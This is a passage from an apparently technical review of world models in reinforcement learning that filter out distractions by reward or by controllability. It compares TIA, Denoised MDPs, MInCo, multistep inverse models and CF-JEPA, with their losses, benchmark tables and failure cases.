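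For policy training, the actor and critic take $s^+$ as their input and imagined futures unfold in $s^+$ only.

### Results with added and natural distractions

In ManyWorld, the simplest test world, the agent has to bring a blue block to a red sphere while other blocks obstruct the camera's view. Dreamer often reconstructed a yellow distractor block in place of the blue one, whereas TIA's task model reconstructed only the blue block and the sphere. With one distractor block, average returns were almost equal, at 246 for TIA and 243 for Dreamer. With two, TIA stayed at 246 and Dreamer fell to 217.

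In the main experiments, Fu and colleagues replaced the plain background behind simulated robots with videos of driving cars. The background made up 63 to 83 percent of the pixels in three of the tasks. The highest possible return is 1,000. Fu and colleagues also moved trained agents to backgrounds from another class of videos, which showed people walking dogs.

| Task | Dreamer, driving videos | TIA, driving videos | TIA trained on driving videos, tested on dog walking | TIA trained on white noise, tested on dog walking |
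|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 184 | 596 | 629 | 355 |
| Walker Run | 520 | 625 | 645 | 346 |
| Cheetah Run | 326 | 557 | 557 | 310 |

TIA's two models together had as many parameters as the single Dreamer model, so its lead doesn't come from size. It also learned better than two methods that train a policy without imagined futures. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages, though. With five random seeds, a two-tailed test gives $p = 0.014$ for Hopper Stand but 0.052 and 0.061 for Walker Run and Cheetah Run. Much of the variance came from the random choice among 737 videos. When Fu and colleagues repeated Cheetah Run with only 16 videos, the variance shrank and TIA was clearly ahead. On Cartpole Swingup and Cup Catch, where the relevant objects are small, Dreamer did very badly under distraction and TIA didn't fix this.

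The last column of the table shows how well the split holds up outside training. The same TIA agents scored between 697 and 745 on the white noise they had trained with, but lost more than half of that when real video appeared. The scores of Dreamer agents trained on noise fell similarly. TIA uses its training content to learn what to set aside, and Fu and colleagues point out that it has no mechanism for revising that choice afterwards.

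The inserted videos might happen to suit the method, so Fu and colleagues also tested it on six Atari games, which contain plenty of clutter of their own. They chose games in which earlier model-based agents had done badly. TIA beat DreamerV2 substantially overall, and in Demon Attack, Robotank and Yars' Revenge it matched or beat strong model-free agents that had trained for twice as long. In these tests, however, the distractor model was added to a full-size task model, adding 12 million parameters to the task model's 20 million.

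Fu and colleagues checked the split by recording how well each model's latent state predicted reward during training. The task model's loss stayed close to the minimum of 0.92, while the distractor model's loss stayed close to that of always predicting the average reward. They conclude that the distractor features are independent of reward. However, they measured the distractor model's loss with the same network whose predictions that model was trained to make worse, so a new network trained afterward would be a stricter check.

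### Noisy sensors, shaky cameras and collapses

Wang and colleagues compared TIA with their own Denoised MDPs, using the weights that TIA's creators recommend. TIA handled a plain video background on Walker Walk but failed in several other settings, for different reasons.

In the noisy sensor setting described earlier, the brightness of a background patch shifts a reading that feeds into the reward. Because the brightness predicts reward, TIA cannot treat it as a distractor. TIA's assumptions place it in $s^+$, along with any video content that helps to forecast it, so the task model ends up modelling the background. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because their theory permits dropping noise that only contributes an additive term to the reward. Someone who wants to keep every reward-relevant variable would call the split correct but very harmful to performance, since TIA's policies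 earned far less reward than those of Denoised MDPs.

TIA handled camera jitter poorly, even though jitter has no effect on reward. Its mask can only combine two images from independent processes, but when the camera shifts three pixels to the left, the robot and the background both move three pixels to the right. The task decoder needs $s^+$ to contain this shift to put the robot in the right place, and the distractor decoder needs the same shift for the background. Wang and colleagues found that in such cases TIA either modelled everything as signal or fitted badly, for instance by drawing the robot in the wrong pose.

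In Reacher Easy, a robot arm has to reach a randomly placed ball, and the reward depends on the distance between them. Wang and colleagues explain that TIA makes the distractor part independent of reward but does nothing to stop it from capturing the arm. In a simplified version of the task, the arm and the ball are each independently in the left or right half of the image with equal probability, and the reward is 1 if they are in the same half and 0 otherwise. The chance of reward is then one half wherever the arm is, so a distractor model that stores only the arm passes the adversarial test. The task model's reward term should still pull the arm into $s^+$, but it is a loss on a single number and may be weak next to the loss for reconstructing a whole image.

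The two papers disagree about Reacher Easy. Fu and colleagues list it among the tasks where TIA narrowed the gap between video and plain backgrounds. Each group ran five seeds, but they used different sets of videos. Wang and colleagues identify a real weakness in the objective, but it evidently doesn't ruin every run.

TIA's distractor model captured nothing in a more cluttered scene, where a robot arm presses a button to turn a television picture green while the lights flicker and the camera shakes.

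Some runs also collapsed after going well. Rewards dropped sharply, and in many cases the adversarial loss spiked at the same moment and the distractor model abruptly stopped contributing to the image. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is adversarial training, in which two networks have opposing objectives. For the few collapses without a spike, they suggest that if TIA's structure can't represent the noise, it may fit the data better by leaving the distractor model unused. Training also took about one and a half times as long as for Denoised MDPs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the adversarial losses. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) instead attributes TIA's slow training to the separate gradient computations that its two models require.

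### What happens to an uncontrollable variable that affects reward

TIA should keep such a variable, as long as the rewards in the training data reveal its effect. The task model's reward term favours storing it in $s^+$, and the adversarial loss penalises storing it in $s^-$. In Robotank, the task model's pictures emphasise the crosshair and the radar that tracks enemy tanks, and the player doesn't steer those tanks. This is the expected result, although it is only one example judged by eye.

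The adversarial loss is a crude way to do this, because its network receives $s^-$ without $s^+$. A variable is safe to leave out of the reward model if it adds no information about reward once the task part is known, $I(r_t; s_t^- \mid s_t^+) = 0$. The loss instead enforces $I(r_t; s_t^-) = 0$, and neither condition implies the other. In the simplified Reacher task, the arm predicts nothing about reward alone but a great deal together with the ball. The bird by the window has no effect on the light in the room, but it flies off when somebody opens the curtain, so its absence predicts reward. Strictly applied, the loss would push the bird out of the distractor model, and the task model would have to reconstruct it.

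This crudeness can help. Suppose the careful driver from the traffic light example, who never enters on red, enters on half of the greens. Whether the car entered already determines every recorded reward, so the task model's reward term does not train it to store the light. But a network given only the light can predict a reward of 0.5 on green and 0 on red, which has a mean squared error of 0.125, compared with 0.1875 for guessing the average. The adversarial loss therefore pushes the light out of $s^-$, and $s^+$ has to store it for the image to be reconstructed correctly. The policy then has access to the light, although the reward predictor still has no example of the penalty for entering on red.

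A pedestrian near a delivery robot is a harder case, closer to Reacher. The collision penalty depends on where both of them are, so the pedestrian's position alone may predict little of it. If the recordings contain collisions, the task model's reward term favors keeping the pedestrian. If nobody in the recordings ever affected the robot's reward, neither reward term does, and the pedestrian can end up among the distractors. Fu and colleagues suspect that TIA would do worse when rewards are very sparse, as penalties for rare accidents are.

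Splitting the state by its correlation with reward also keeps any proxy that coincided with reward in training, such as the white cord, so a reward filter can contribute to an agent learning the wrong goal.

Fu and colleagues concede that their independence assumption may also be too strong. If blocks in ManyWorld could collide, a distractor block would affect the target. They expect training to sort such cases sensibly, because a block that pushes the target matters much more to the task than one that briefly hides it. They switched collisions off, so their experiments don't test this.

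### Dependence between the parts, and conflict between the losses

The underlying cause of the camera jitter problem, which later work addresses in the encoder, is that each encoder in TIA estimates its own part of the state from the image without access to the other's estimate. Even if the robot and the camera move independently, observing the image makes their movements dependent. Suppose the robot appears 10 pixels further right than before. If the camera accounts for 3 of those pixels, the robot must have moved 7, and if the camera accounts for 8, the robot moved 2. Statisticians call a common effect of two causes, such as the image here, a collider.

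Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Conditional Dependence for Efficient World Model Denoising*, build this dependence into the model. Their agent, CsDreamer, modifies Dreamer's latent state model so that the task-relevant and irrelevant parts meet in a collider, which lets inference account for the link between them. A decoupling regularisation limits the link's effect, presumably because an encoder with unrestricted use of the noise could bring it back into the task part. They report that CsDreamer outperforms existing approaches in environments with complex noise. The change improves the estimate of each part but doesn't by itself determine which variables should count as relevant.

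Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MInCo*, find fault with something TIA inherited from Dreamer. The image term rewards a latent state for containing as much information about the image as possible. The KL term penalises information that the dynamics predictor couldn't have derived from the previous state and action. They make this precise with two inequalities, in which $h(o)$ is the entropy of the images:

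$$\mathbb{E}[\ln q(o \mid s)] + h(o) \le I(s; o), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}_t] \ge I(s_t; o_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Training raises the left side of the first and lowers the left side of the second, so the two terms pull the encoder in opposite directions. This does little harm with a still background, since most changes in the image follow from the agent's action. With a moving background, much of each new image is unpredictable, and the KL term penalizes all of the unpredictable content, including the useful parts.

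MInCo drops both the decoder and the split into two models. It makes two randomly shifted copies of each image and trains the encoder to give them matching codes. To keep this easy task from dominating, MInCo starts the weight of the KL term between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ and increases it exponentially up to a ceiling. Reward prediction stays as in Dreamer, so training still encourages the latent state to include uncontrollable variables that predict reward.

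To test for conflict, Sun and colleagues recorded how often the gradients of the image term and the KL term pointed in broadly the same direction during training on Walker Walk. The gradients did so more than half the time for MInCo and less than half the time for Dreamer, TIA, Denoised MDPs and Iso-Dream. This test covered only one task, and MInCo's figure uses its matching loss in place of an image term. On six control tasks with video backgrounds, MInCo's final performance was higher than that of every other method tested, including TIA. It scored 736 on Cheetah Run and 854 on Hopper Stand, where Dreamer scored 100 and 24. These scores aren't comparable with those Fu and colleagues report, since Dreamer scored 326 on Cheetah Run in their experiments.

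Removing the growing KL weight greatly lowered MInCo's performance. Adding it to an ordinary Dreamer, with its decoder kept, clearly raised performance, so balancing the losses over time may remove some of the apparent need for a second model. Another MInCo loss trains the encoder so that the action taken between two images can be predicted from their encodings, which favours whatever the agent controls. This loss helped a little in the harder tasks, but in some of the easy ones the difference wasn't statistically significant.

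## Splitting the state by the agent's actions with inverse models

MInCo uses the recorded actions as one training signal among several. Other methods base the entire split on the actions, keeping whatever helps to identify the action the agent took and dropping everything else. They need no reward, so a designer can train the model before choosing a task. However, these methods are controllability filters. The agent controls neither a traffic light nor a flickering lamp, so they don't favor keeping the traffic light, even when the task depends on it.

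### What two successive states reveal about an action

An *inverse dynamics model* predicts which action the agent took from the states before and after it. If a robot's gripper is further left in the second image than in the first, the command was probably "left". The clouds outside the window have moved too, but they would have moved the same way under any command, so they don't help the model predict it.

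Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $x$ again be the part of the state that responds to the agent and $y$ the autonomous part, and suppose that the policy that collected the data, $\pi(a \mid x)$, looked only at $x$. Then

$$P(a \mid x, y, x', y') = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)\,P(x' \mid x, a)\,P(y' \mid y)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid x)\,P(x' \mid x, b)\,P(y' \mid y)} = P(a \mid x, x')$$

The factor $P(y' \mid y)$ is the same for every action, so it cancels. Knowing $y$ therefore doesn't improve the prediction of the action, and an encoder trained for that prediction doesn't need to store $y$.

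The derivation assumes that $y$ never affects $x$ and that the actions in the data were chosen without regard to $y$, but either assumption may not hold in practice. Wind moves a sailing boat, so $P(x' \mid x, a)$ becomes $P(x' \mid x, y, a)$, and the model needs the wind to infer the rudder action. Drivers brake at red lights, so the light helps predict whether the driver braked when the car's motion leaves this unclear. In both cases the inverse loss favours keeping an uncontrollable variable for reasons unrelated to its effect on the reward.

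Having no reason to store something is not yet a reason to discard it. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, combine the inverse model with a forward one. Their encoder turns each image into a latent state $z_t$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert g(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$$

The forward model $g$ predicts the next latent state, and the inverse model $h$ recovers the action. There is no decoder. With the forward loss alone, the encoder could give every image the same code, which is perfectly predictable but useless, a failure called *collapse*. The inverse loss prevents this, because with identical codes the inverse model can only predict the average action. The forward loss also discourages the encoder from storing anything that is hard to predict.

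Ivashkov and colleagues tested what such a model keeps by training it on images of a coloured dot that each action moves. The latent state had 64 dimensions, but the codes varied almost entirely along two of them, which matched the dot's two coordinates. When they added a second dot that moved randomly, the model still used only as many dimensions as the agent controlled. A random dot is the easiest thing to filter out, since storing it would raise the forward loss. Storing an uncontrolled object that moves predictably would raise that loss less, but no term in the loss favours storing it.

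### Effects that arrive after more than one step

A one-step inverse model can also leave out parts of the state that the agent controls. As Liu and colleagues describe the cartpole task, a push affects the cart immediately and the pole one step later. The model can infer each push from the cart's change in speed, so the inverse loss alone doesn't require it to store information about the pole, which the agent has to balance.

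Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) formalize this problem in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. Suppose a robot at the entrance of a building turns left into the west hall or right into the east hall. Driving forward from either hall takes it onto that hall's terrace. A one-step model's input is either the west hall followed by the west terrace or the east hall followed by the east terrace. The action is "forward" both times, so the encoder can give the two terraces the same code without increasing its loss. Efroni and colleagues prove that a one-step model may merge any two states that share no predecessor. Exploration can then fail because an agent trying to reach "the terrace" succeeds on either one and may never visit the other.

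Comparing images further apart in time solves this. Given an image of the entrance and one of a terrace two steps later, the model can predict the first action (left or right) only if the codes distinguish the terraces.

Efroni and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm called Predictive Path Elimination (PPE). PPE keeps one action sequence for each controllable state it has found so far, extends each sequence by every possible action, and runs the extended sequences. A classifier then predicts from the final image which sequence led there. If it can't tell two sequences apart, they end in the same controllable state, and PPE deletes one. Because PPE fixes each sequence in advance, the actions cannot depend on $y$.

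The guarantee requires nearly deterministic controllable dynamics and a nearly fixed starting state. Under these conditions, the number of episodes PPE needs grows with the number of controllable states, but not with the number of autonomous ones. In Efroni and colleagues' example of an agent walking beside a pond, more ducks would make the images more varied without making the task harder to learn. In a test that required the right choice among ten actions at every step, PPE succeeded at every length tried, up to 40 steps. An agent that explored with a one-step inverse model failed to solve even the 5-step version within 500,000 episodes.

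PPE has to return to the start for every sequence. The Agent Control-Endogenous State algorithm, or AC-State, which Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) present in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, can learn from a single long recording. Its encoder $\phi$ and classifier $f$ minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AC}} = \mathbb{E}_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}}\left[-\ln f\big(a_t \mid \phi(o_t), \phi(o_{t+k}), k\big)\right]$$

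The classifier receives the codes of two images $k$ steps apart, and $k$ itself, and predicts the first action taken between them. Many encoders achieve the lowest possible loss, including one that memorises the entire image. AC-State therefore selects the one with the fewest distinct codes, in practice by forcing the codes through a discrete bottleneck. This removes details the agent can't control, such as the ducks. Lamb and colleagues report nearly exact recovery of the controllable state for a robot arm under changing light. They also tested AC-State in a maze shared with other agents and in a house simulator.

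### Too few steps, and worlds that run in cycles

Lamb and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any controllable state to any other in at most $D$ steps, and argue that $K = D$ is then large enough. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) shows that looking $D$ steps ahead is not always enough.

Their counterexample has four states, which we can picture as a delivery van's depot and three stops. At the depot, the van chooses between a long loop with two stops and a short loop with one. Everywhere else it can only drive on. It can get from any state to any other within three steps, so $D = 3$. One step after leaving the depot, the van is at the first long stop or the short stop. After two steps it is at the second long stop or back at the depot, and after three it can be anywhere except the second long stop. So within three steps, the van is never at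 the second long stop and the short stop after the same number of steps. Since the classifier is given the number of steps, the encoder can merge these two states. The van could be at either one after four steps, and which one then depends on the first choice.

Levine and colleagues call this number the *witness distance* of two states. It is the smallest $k$ for which some third state leads to both in exactly $k$ steps. They prove that if it is finite, it is at most $2D^2 + D$. For $D = 10$, that means looking up to 210 steps ahead instead of 10. They also construct cases that need on the order of $D^2$ steps, so the bound cannot be much smaller in general.

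The witness distance can also be infinite. For example, if a robot must move one square horizontally or vertically on a chessboard at every step, the colour of its square changes each time. No starting square then leads to both a black and a white square in the same number of steps, so AC-State may merge squares of different colours however large $K$ is.

The remedy, an algorithm called ACDF, adds a forward loss, which trains a second network to predict the next code from the present code and the action. If the encoder merges two squares from which the same action leads to different places, this prediction fails. Levine and colleagues prove that, with a sufficient $K$ and unlimited data, any encoder that minimises the combined loss captures the controllable part correctly. In a test with nine mazes side by side, the agent moved in one while random agents moved in the others. AC-State and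 ACDF each learned a usable encoder in all 20 runs. When the dynamics were cyclic, AC-State succeeded in 1 run of 20 and ACDF in 19.

Levine and colleagues describe these failures as edge cases in some sense, since AC-State works with $K = D$ if there is even one state in which the agent can stay put. They also show that there can be more than one correct split, which matters more for anyone who has to judge one. For example, suppose the agent can toggle a lamp, and a clock alternates between tick and tock. "The lamp is on" and "the lamp is on exactly when the clock shows tick" both respond predictably to the agent's actions. Either can serve as the controllable part, although the second mixes in the clock.

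### CF-JEPA, a model with two latent parts

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) keeps the uncontrollable content in a separate part of the model. CF-JEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the encoding of the next image without reconstructing the image. It learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards.

The encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, 128 for the controllable part $z^c$ and 64 for the uncontrollable part $z^u$. Each part has its own predictor, and only the first receives the action:

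$$\hat z^c_{t+1} = g(z^c_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z^u_{t+1} = h(z^u_t)$$

Four losses train the model together:

$$L_{\text{forward}} + \alpha L_{\text{inverse}} + \beta L_{\text{adversarial}} + \gamma L_{\text{SIGReg}}$$

The forward loss is the error of the two predictors. The inverse loss trains a network to recover the action from $z^c_t$ and $z^c_{t+1}$, which encourages $z^c$ to hold the information that identifies the action. The adversarial loss is the same as TIA's but uses the action instead of the reward, so it penalises the encoder when the action can be predicted from $z^u_t$ and $z^u_{t+1}$. SIGReg prevents collapse by pushing the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in all directions.

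To act, the agent encodes a picture of the goal. A planner samples 300 action sequences, uses $g$ to predict where each would lead, and samples again around the best ones, for 30 rounds. The best sequences are those with the smallest distance between their predicted $z^c$ and the goal's $z^c$, summed over the steps, and the planner does not use $z^u$.

Byrd and colleagues compare CF-JEPA with two models that plan with the whole latent state. LeWM, which CF-JEPA builds on, has only the forward loss and SIGReg. The sensorimotor world model (SMWM) from Ivashkov and colleagues has the forward and inverse losses. For the test with distractors, all three models were trained on images in which two coloured rectangles slide along the edge of the frame and never cover the task. The figures are success rates.

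| Task | LeWM, plain | SMWM, plain | CF-JEPA, plain | LeWM, two distractors | SMWM, two distractors | CF-JEPA, two distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm to a pose) | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT (push a block into place) | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| OGBench Cube (move a cube) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TwoRoom (go from room to room) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

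On Reacher, two rectangles that cover nothing of interest were enough to ruin both rivals, while CF-JEPA still succeeded in almost half the trials. Byrd and colleagues suspect that the arm is so thin that it gives the other models little to hold on to. Without distractors, however, CF-JEPA came last on Reacher, far behind LeWM. SMWM has a similar deficit there, so they attribute it to the inverse loss that the two models share. (The plain scores of the rivals come from their own papers.)

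On PushT, CF-JEPA and SMWM performed similarly with two rectangles, but CF-JEPA did better with more. With 64 rectangles, SMWM fell to 0.27, with wide variation between training runs, and CF-JEPA fell to 0.57. The Cube results are weak evidence about perception, because the robot's controller works out the joint movements itself. The success rate stayed the same even with the camera turned away from the robot. In another simulated task, where the model had to command the joints directly among 16 distractors, CF-JEPA led SMWM by 0.83 to 0.79 when success meant stopping within 6 centimetres of the goal, and by 0.35 to 0.22 when it meant stopping within 2 centimetres.

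CF-JEPA did better on PushT with two distractors than with none (0.87 against 0.78). Byrd and colleagues suggest that SIGReg forces the model to fill $z^u$ even when the scene contains nothing uncontrollable, so information about the task ends up there, where the planner can't use it. Their probes of the block's position and angle fit this explanation. The one-step inverse model probably contributes too. The pusher responds to each command at once, but the block moves only when the pusher touches it, so the action can be inferred from most pairs of images without the block. The inverse loss therefore does little to keep the block in $z^c$, and when the block is at rest, its presence in $z^u$ gives the adversarial network no information about the action. The clearest pressure to keep the block out of $z^u$ comes from $h$, which can't predict how a pushed block moves without knowing the action.

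The experiments show that the complete method tolerates this kind of clutter better than the methods it was compared with. They don't isolate the benefit of the split, because CF-JEPA differs from SMWM in having two latent parts, an adversarial loss, and SIGReg. The rectangles also fully satisfy the theory's assumptions. They affect neither the robot nor the goal, and Byrd and colleagues added them to existing recordings, so the policies that collected the data could not react to them.

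### Signals, moving targets and people

CF-JEPA assumes the same separate dynamics as the theorem about additive rewards. The theorem also requires a condition on how $y$ enters the reward, which CF-JEPA cannot check because it uses no reward. If the split works exactly as intended, two scenes that differ only in $y$ have the same $z^c$, so the planner produces the same plan for both. A car at a junction would get the same plan whether the light was red or green, as would an arm that should catch a rolling ball, wherever the ball was.

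The goal picture doesn't help, because the cost compares only $z^c$ and so can't express a goal about something the agent doesn't move. If a designer supplied a picture in which the gripper is at the shelf and the doorway is clear of people, the planner would try to match the gripper's position whether or not anyone was in the doorway.

Efroni and colleagues allow rewards to depend on the autonomous part. In that case, their algorithm uses the filtered states only to explore, then trains a policy on the full observations. CF-JEPA has no such second stage, although $z^u$ may still contain the information that stage would need.

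People are harder to classify than traffic lights because they can get in the robot's way. Lamb and colleagues count an obstacle that blocks a robot arm as part of the controllable state, since it affects what the arm can do. They call something exogenous only if it can never interact with the agent, like the traffic on the far side of a divided motorway. A pedestrian who might step in front of a robot is therefore not exogenous. But the pedestrian doesn't fit into the controllable part either, because the theory requires that part to change deterministically and the agent to be able to bring about any of its states.

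Whether a trained model keeps a pedestrian in $z^c$ depends on how that person behaves. Someone who steps aside for the robot provides evidence of its actions, so the inverse loss may favour keeping them. Someone looking at a phone walks on regardless and provides no such evidence, so the filter is most likely to remove the person who is least likely to avoid a collision. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) uses a test with a similar bias. It identifies controllable variables by comparing what happens after each action with what happens when the agent does nothing, and the person with the phone behaves the same either way.

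Byrd and colleagues assume that nothing uncontrollable affects the controllable part of the state, and they acknowledge that the model would need an extension to handle cases like a person working beside the robot.

The earlier *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet, 2022) shows what a first extension could look like. It also splits the latent state in two, but its predictor for the controllable part receives both parts. In its mazes, the agent's position is controllable and the walls are not, and predicting a move requires knowing whether a wall is in the way. The same change would let CF-JEPA predict that a person will block the arm, but not how the person responds to the arm, because the predictor for the uncontrollable part would still receive only that part. To make the robot keep its distance from someone who isn't blocking it, the cost would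 also have to depend on where the person is, so the planner would need access to $z^u$. Iso-Dream provides similar access by combining an inverse loss with a policy that uses the uncontrollable part.

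## Splitting by both action and reward in Denoised MDPs

CF-JEPA sorts information by the agent's actions, and TIA sorts it by reward. Denoised MDPs, the world models that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, use both criteria and need no adversarial network. The model's structure limits what each part of the latent state can depend on and affect, and an information penalty keeps the part given to the policy as small as possible.

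### Three parts and their connections

The latent state consists of three parts, $x_t$, $y_t$ and $z_t$. The model predicts each from different inputs, and only the first two come with a reward:

$$x_t \sim p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad r_x \sim p(r_x \mid x_t)$$

$$y_t \sim p(y_t \mid y_{t-1}), \qquad r_y \sim p(r_y \mid y_t)$$

$$z_t \sim p(z_t \mid x_t, y_t, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The total reward is $r = r_x + r_y$, and a single decoder generates the image $o_t$ from $x$, $y$ and $z$. In the morning scene, the curtain belongs in $x$. The weather and the plane change on their own, so they can go into $y$, where $r_y$ accounts for the weather's contribution to the light. The bird goes into $z$, which may depend on everything else but affects only itself and the image. The policy receives only $x$ and learns only from $r_x$.

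The recordings contain only the total reward, so the model has to learn how to split it into $r_x$ and $r_y$. It predicts an independent Gaussian distribution for each. The sum $r_x + r_y$ is then also Gaussian, so the model can compute the probability of each recorded total directly.

A simpler version leaves out $z$. Because $y$ cannot depend on the action, $x$ then has to include both the bird and the curtain. Wang and colleagues use this two-part version for all their main results. On Cheetah Run it often did slightly better than the three-part version, and training took 23 hours instead of 26. They suspect that the extra part makes the model harder to fit. Their main results therefore provide little evidence about how well the method removes things that the agent controls but that don't affect reward, which $z$ is meant to capture.

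### Choosing among splits that fit equally well

This structure can fit the same recordings in many ways. A model could put the weather into $x$ along with the curtain, leave only the plane in $y$, and predict every image and reward just as accurately. In the extreme case, $x$ holds the entire state and nothing is separated out.

Wang and colleagues therefore look for the fit whose $x$ contains the least information about the observations, measured by

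$$I(x_{1:T};\, o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T})$$

This is the mutual information between the full sequences of $x$ and images, given the actions. Because the actions are given, storing a robot's position adds almost no information after the first step if that position follows exactly from its starting point and commands. A random background adds information at every step, so moving it out of $x$ lowers the total a lot.

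The penalty doesn't resolve every ambiguity. In the earlier example of a lamp that the agent toggles and a clock that alternates between tick and tock, "the lamp is on" and "the lamp is on exactly when the clock shows tick" are both one-bit choices of $x$. But if the agent gets a reward whenever the lamp is on, only the first choice lets the model write the reward as a sum of a term for $x$ and a term for the clock. The reward model can therefore rule out a split that mixes the lamp with the clock, which a method without rewards can't do.

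### Deriving the loss

Training should make the recorded images and rewards as probable as possible given the actions, which means minimising $-\ln p(o, r \mid a)$. Computing this exactly would require averaging over every possible sequence of latent states. As in Dreamer, an encoder $q$ proposes likely ones instead, and training minimises an upper bound:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-}x} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-}y} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-}z}$$

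The first term is the error in reconstructing images and rewards. The KL terms are those of Dreamer, one for each part of the latent state, summed over all time steps.

The information penalty turns out to need no new network. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over $x$ for a particular recording and the average of these distributions over all recordings with the same actions, $\bar q(x \mid a)$. This average is hard to compute, but for any substitute $\rho(x \mid a)$,

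$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x \mid o, a)\,\Vert\,\rho(x \mid a)\big)\big] = I(x; o \mid a) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar q(x \mid a)\,\Vert\,\rho(x \mid a)\big)$$

The last term is never negative, so the left side is at least as large as the mutual information and equals it for the best $\rho$. The dynamics predictor for $x$ can serve as $\rho$, which makes the left side $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-}x}$, a term the loss already contains. (The derivation treats the encoder as roughly the true posterior of the model, which training encourages.) Adding the penalty with weight $c$ therefore just increases the weight on that term:

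$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + (1+c)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-}x} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-}y} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-}z}$$

A large $c$ makes the whole loss large, and the learning rate would need retuning for every value. In practice, Wang and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-}x} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-}y} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-}z}\right), \qquad \alpha > 0,\quad 0 < \beta \leq 1$$

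$\beta$ corresponds to $1/(1+c)$ once we divide the previous loss by $1+c$. The division also scales down the reconstruction error in the loss, but for Gaussian predictions with fixed variance, this is equivalent to choosing a different variance.

The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes information in $x$ relative to $y$. At $\beta = 1$, the penalties are equal. At 0.125, the value for the robot desk experiments described below, the loss penalizes content that the model fails to predict eight times as heavily in $x$ as in $y$. The other weight, $\alpha$, balances all the KL terms against the reconstruction error. It should grow roughly with the number of pixels, and Wang and colleagues set it to 1 for 64 by 64 images and 2 for 96 by 96 images.

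Like Dreamer, the model ignores the KL term for $x$ while it is below 3 nats (about 4.3 bits). The terms for $y$ and $z$ always count, because Wang and colleagues don't want the model to store information in the parts that the policy never sees.

The loss is looser than the definition it replaces, which picks the model with the least informative $x$ from only those that fit the data. Because the loss adds the penalty to the errors, a model with a somewhat worse fit can have a lower total loss if its $x$ is less informative.

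### The training loop

Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment. At each moment the encoder estimates $x$, and the policy picks an action from it. The images, actions and rewards go into the store of recordings.
2. The model and the encoder train on a batch of recorded segments with the loss above.
3. The encoder converts recorded segments into sequences of $x$, the reward model supplies the expected $r_x$ for each step, and the policy trains on these.

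For the third step, Wang and colleagues tried two algorithms. One, like Dreamer, simulates 15 steps ahead with the learned dynamics of $x$ and adjusts the policy by passing gradients back through those steps. The other, soft actor-critic (SAC), is a standard algorithm that learns from recorded transitions without simulating new ones.

Besides saving capacity, training on $r_x$ gives the policy a less noisy signal if $r_y$ captures the variation in reward that the agent can't influence. Dietterich and colleagues gave the same reason in their cellular network example. The risk is that the policy's objective excludes any reward the model assigns to $y$.

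### Four kinds of noise in three control tasks

The first benchmark takes three simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. In Cheetah Run a two-legged cheetah has to run fast, in Walker Walk a two-legged figure has to walk, and in Reacher Easy an arm has to reach a ball. Each task comes in four variants:

- **Noiseless:** the original scene.
- **Video background:** greyscale clips from Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of human activities, replace the background.
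- **Noisy sensor:** in addition to the video, the average brightness of a background patch, minus 0.5, shifts one sensor reading that feeds into the reward. The reading is the cheetah's speed, the height of the walker's torso, or the distance from the arm's fingertip to the ball.
- **Camera jitter:** in addition to the video, the whole image drifts along a smooth random path.

Every method was trained for a million environment steps. Dreamer, TIA and the Denoised MDP each had about 7.5 million parameters. Wang and colleagues also ran four methods that don't plan with a world model. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) is designed to give the same code to states with the same rewards and dynamics. PI-SAC keeps whatever helps predict the near future, and Wang and colleagues point out that this can include people moving in the background. CURL trains its encoder to match randomly cropped copies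 of the same image. The fourth method, SAC, had direct access to the simulator's state and served as a rough upper bound. The table gives returns averaged over the three tasks and five runs. In these results, the three world models used Dreamer's method of training the policy.

| Variant | Denoised MDP | Dreamer | TIA | DBC | PI-SAC | CURL | SAC on true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 801 | 849 | 770 | 297 | 246 | 417 | 910 |
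| Video background | 598 | 228 | 407 | 188 | 132 | 478 | 910 |
| Video and noisy sensor | 563 | 212 | 261 | 80 | 153 | 354 | 920 |
| Video and camera jitter | 254 | 99 | 152 | 68 | 92 | 390 | 910 |

The Denoised MDP did better than Dreamer and TIA in every noisy variant. Its lead over TIA was greatest with the noisy sensor, whose noise TIA has to treat as signal. Adding sensor noise to the video lowered the Denoised MDP's return by only 35 points. Dreamer did slightly better in the noiseless scene, where there is no noise to remove.

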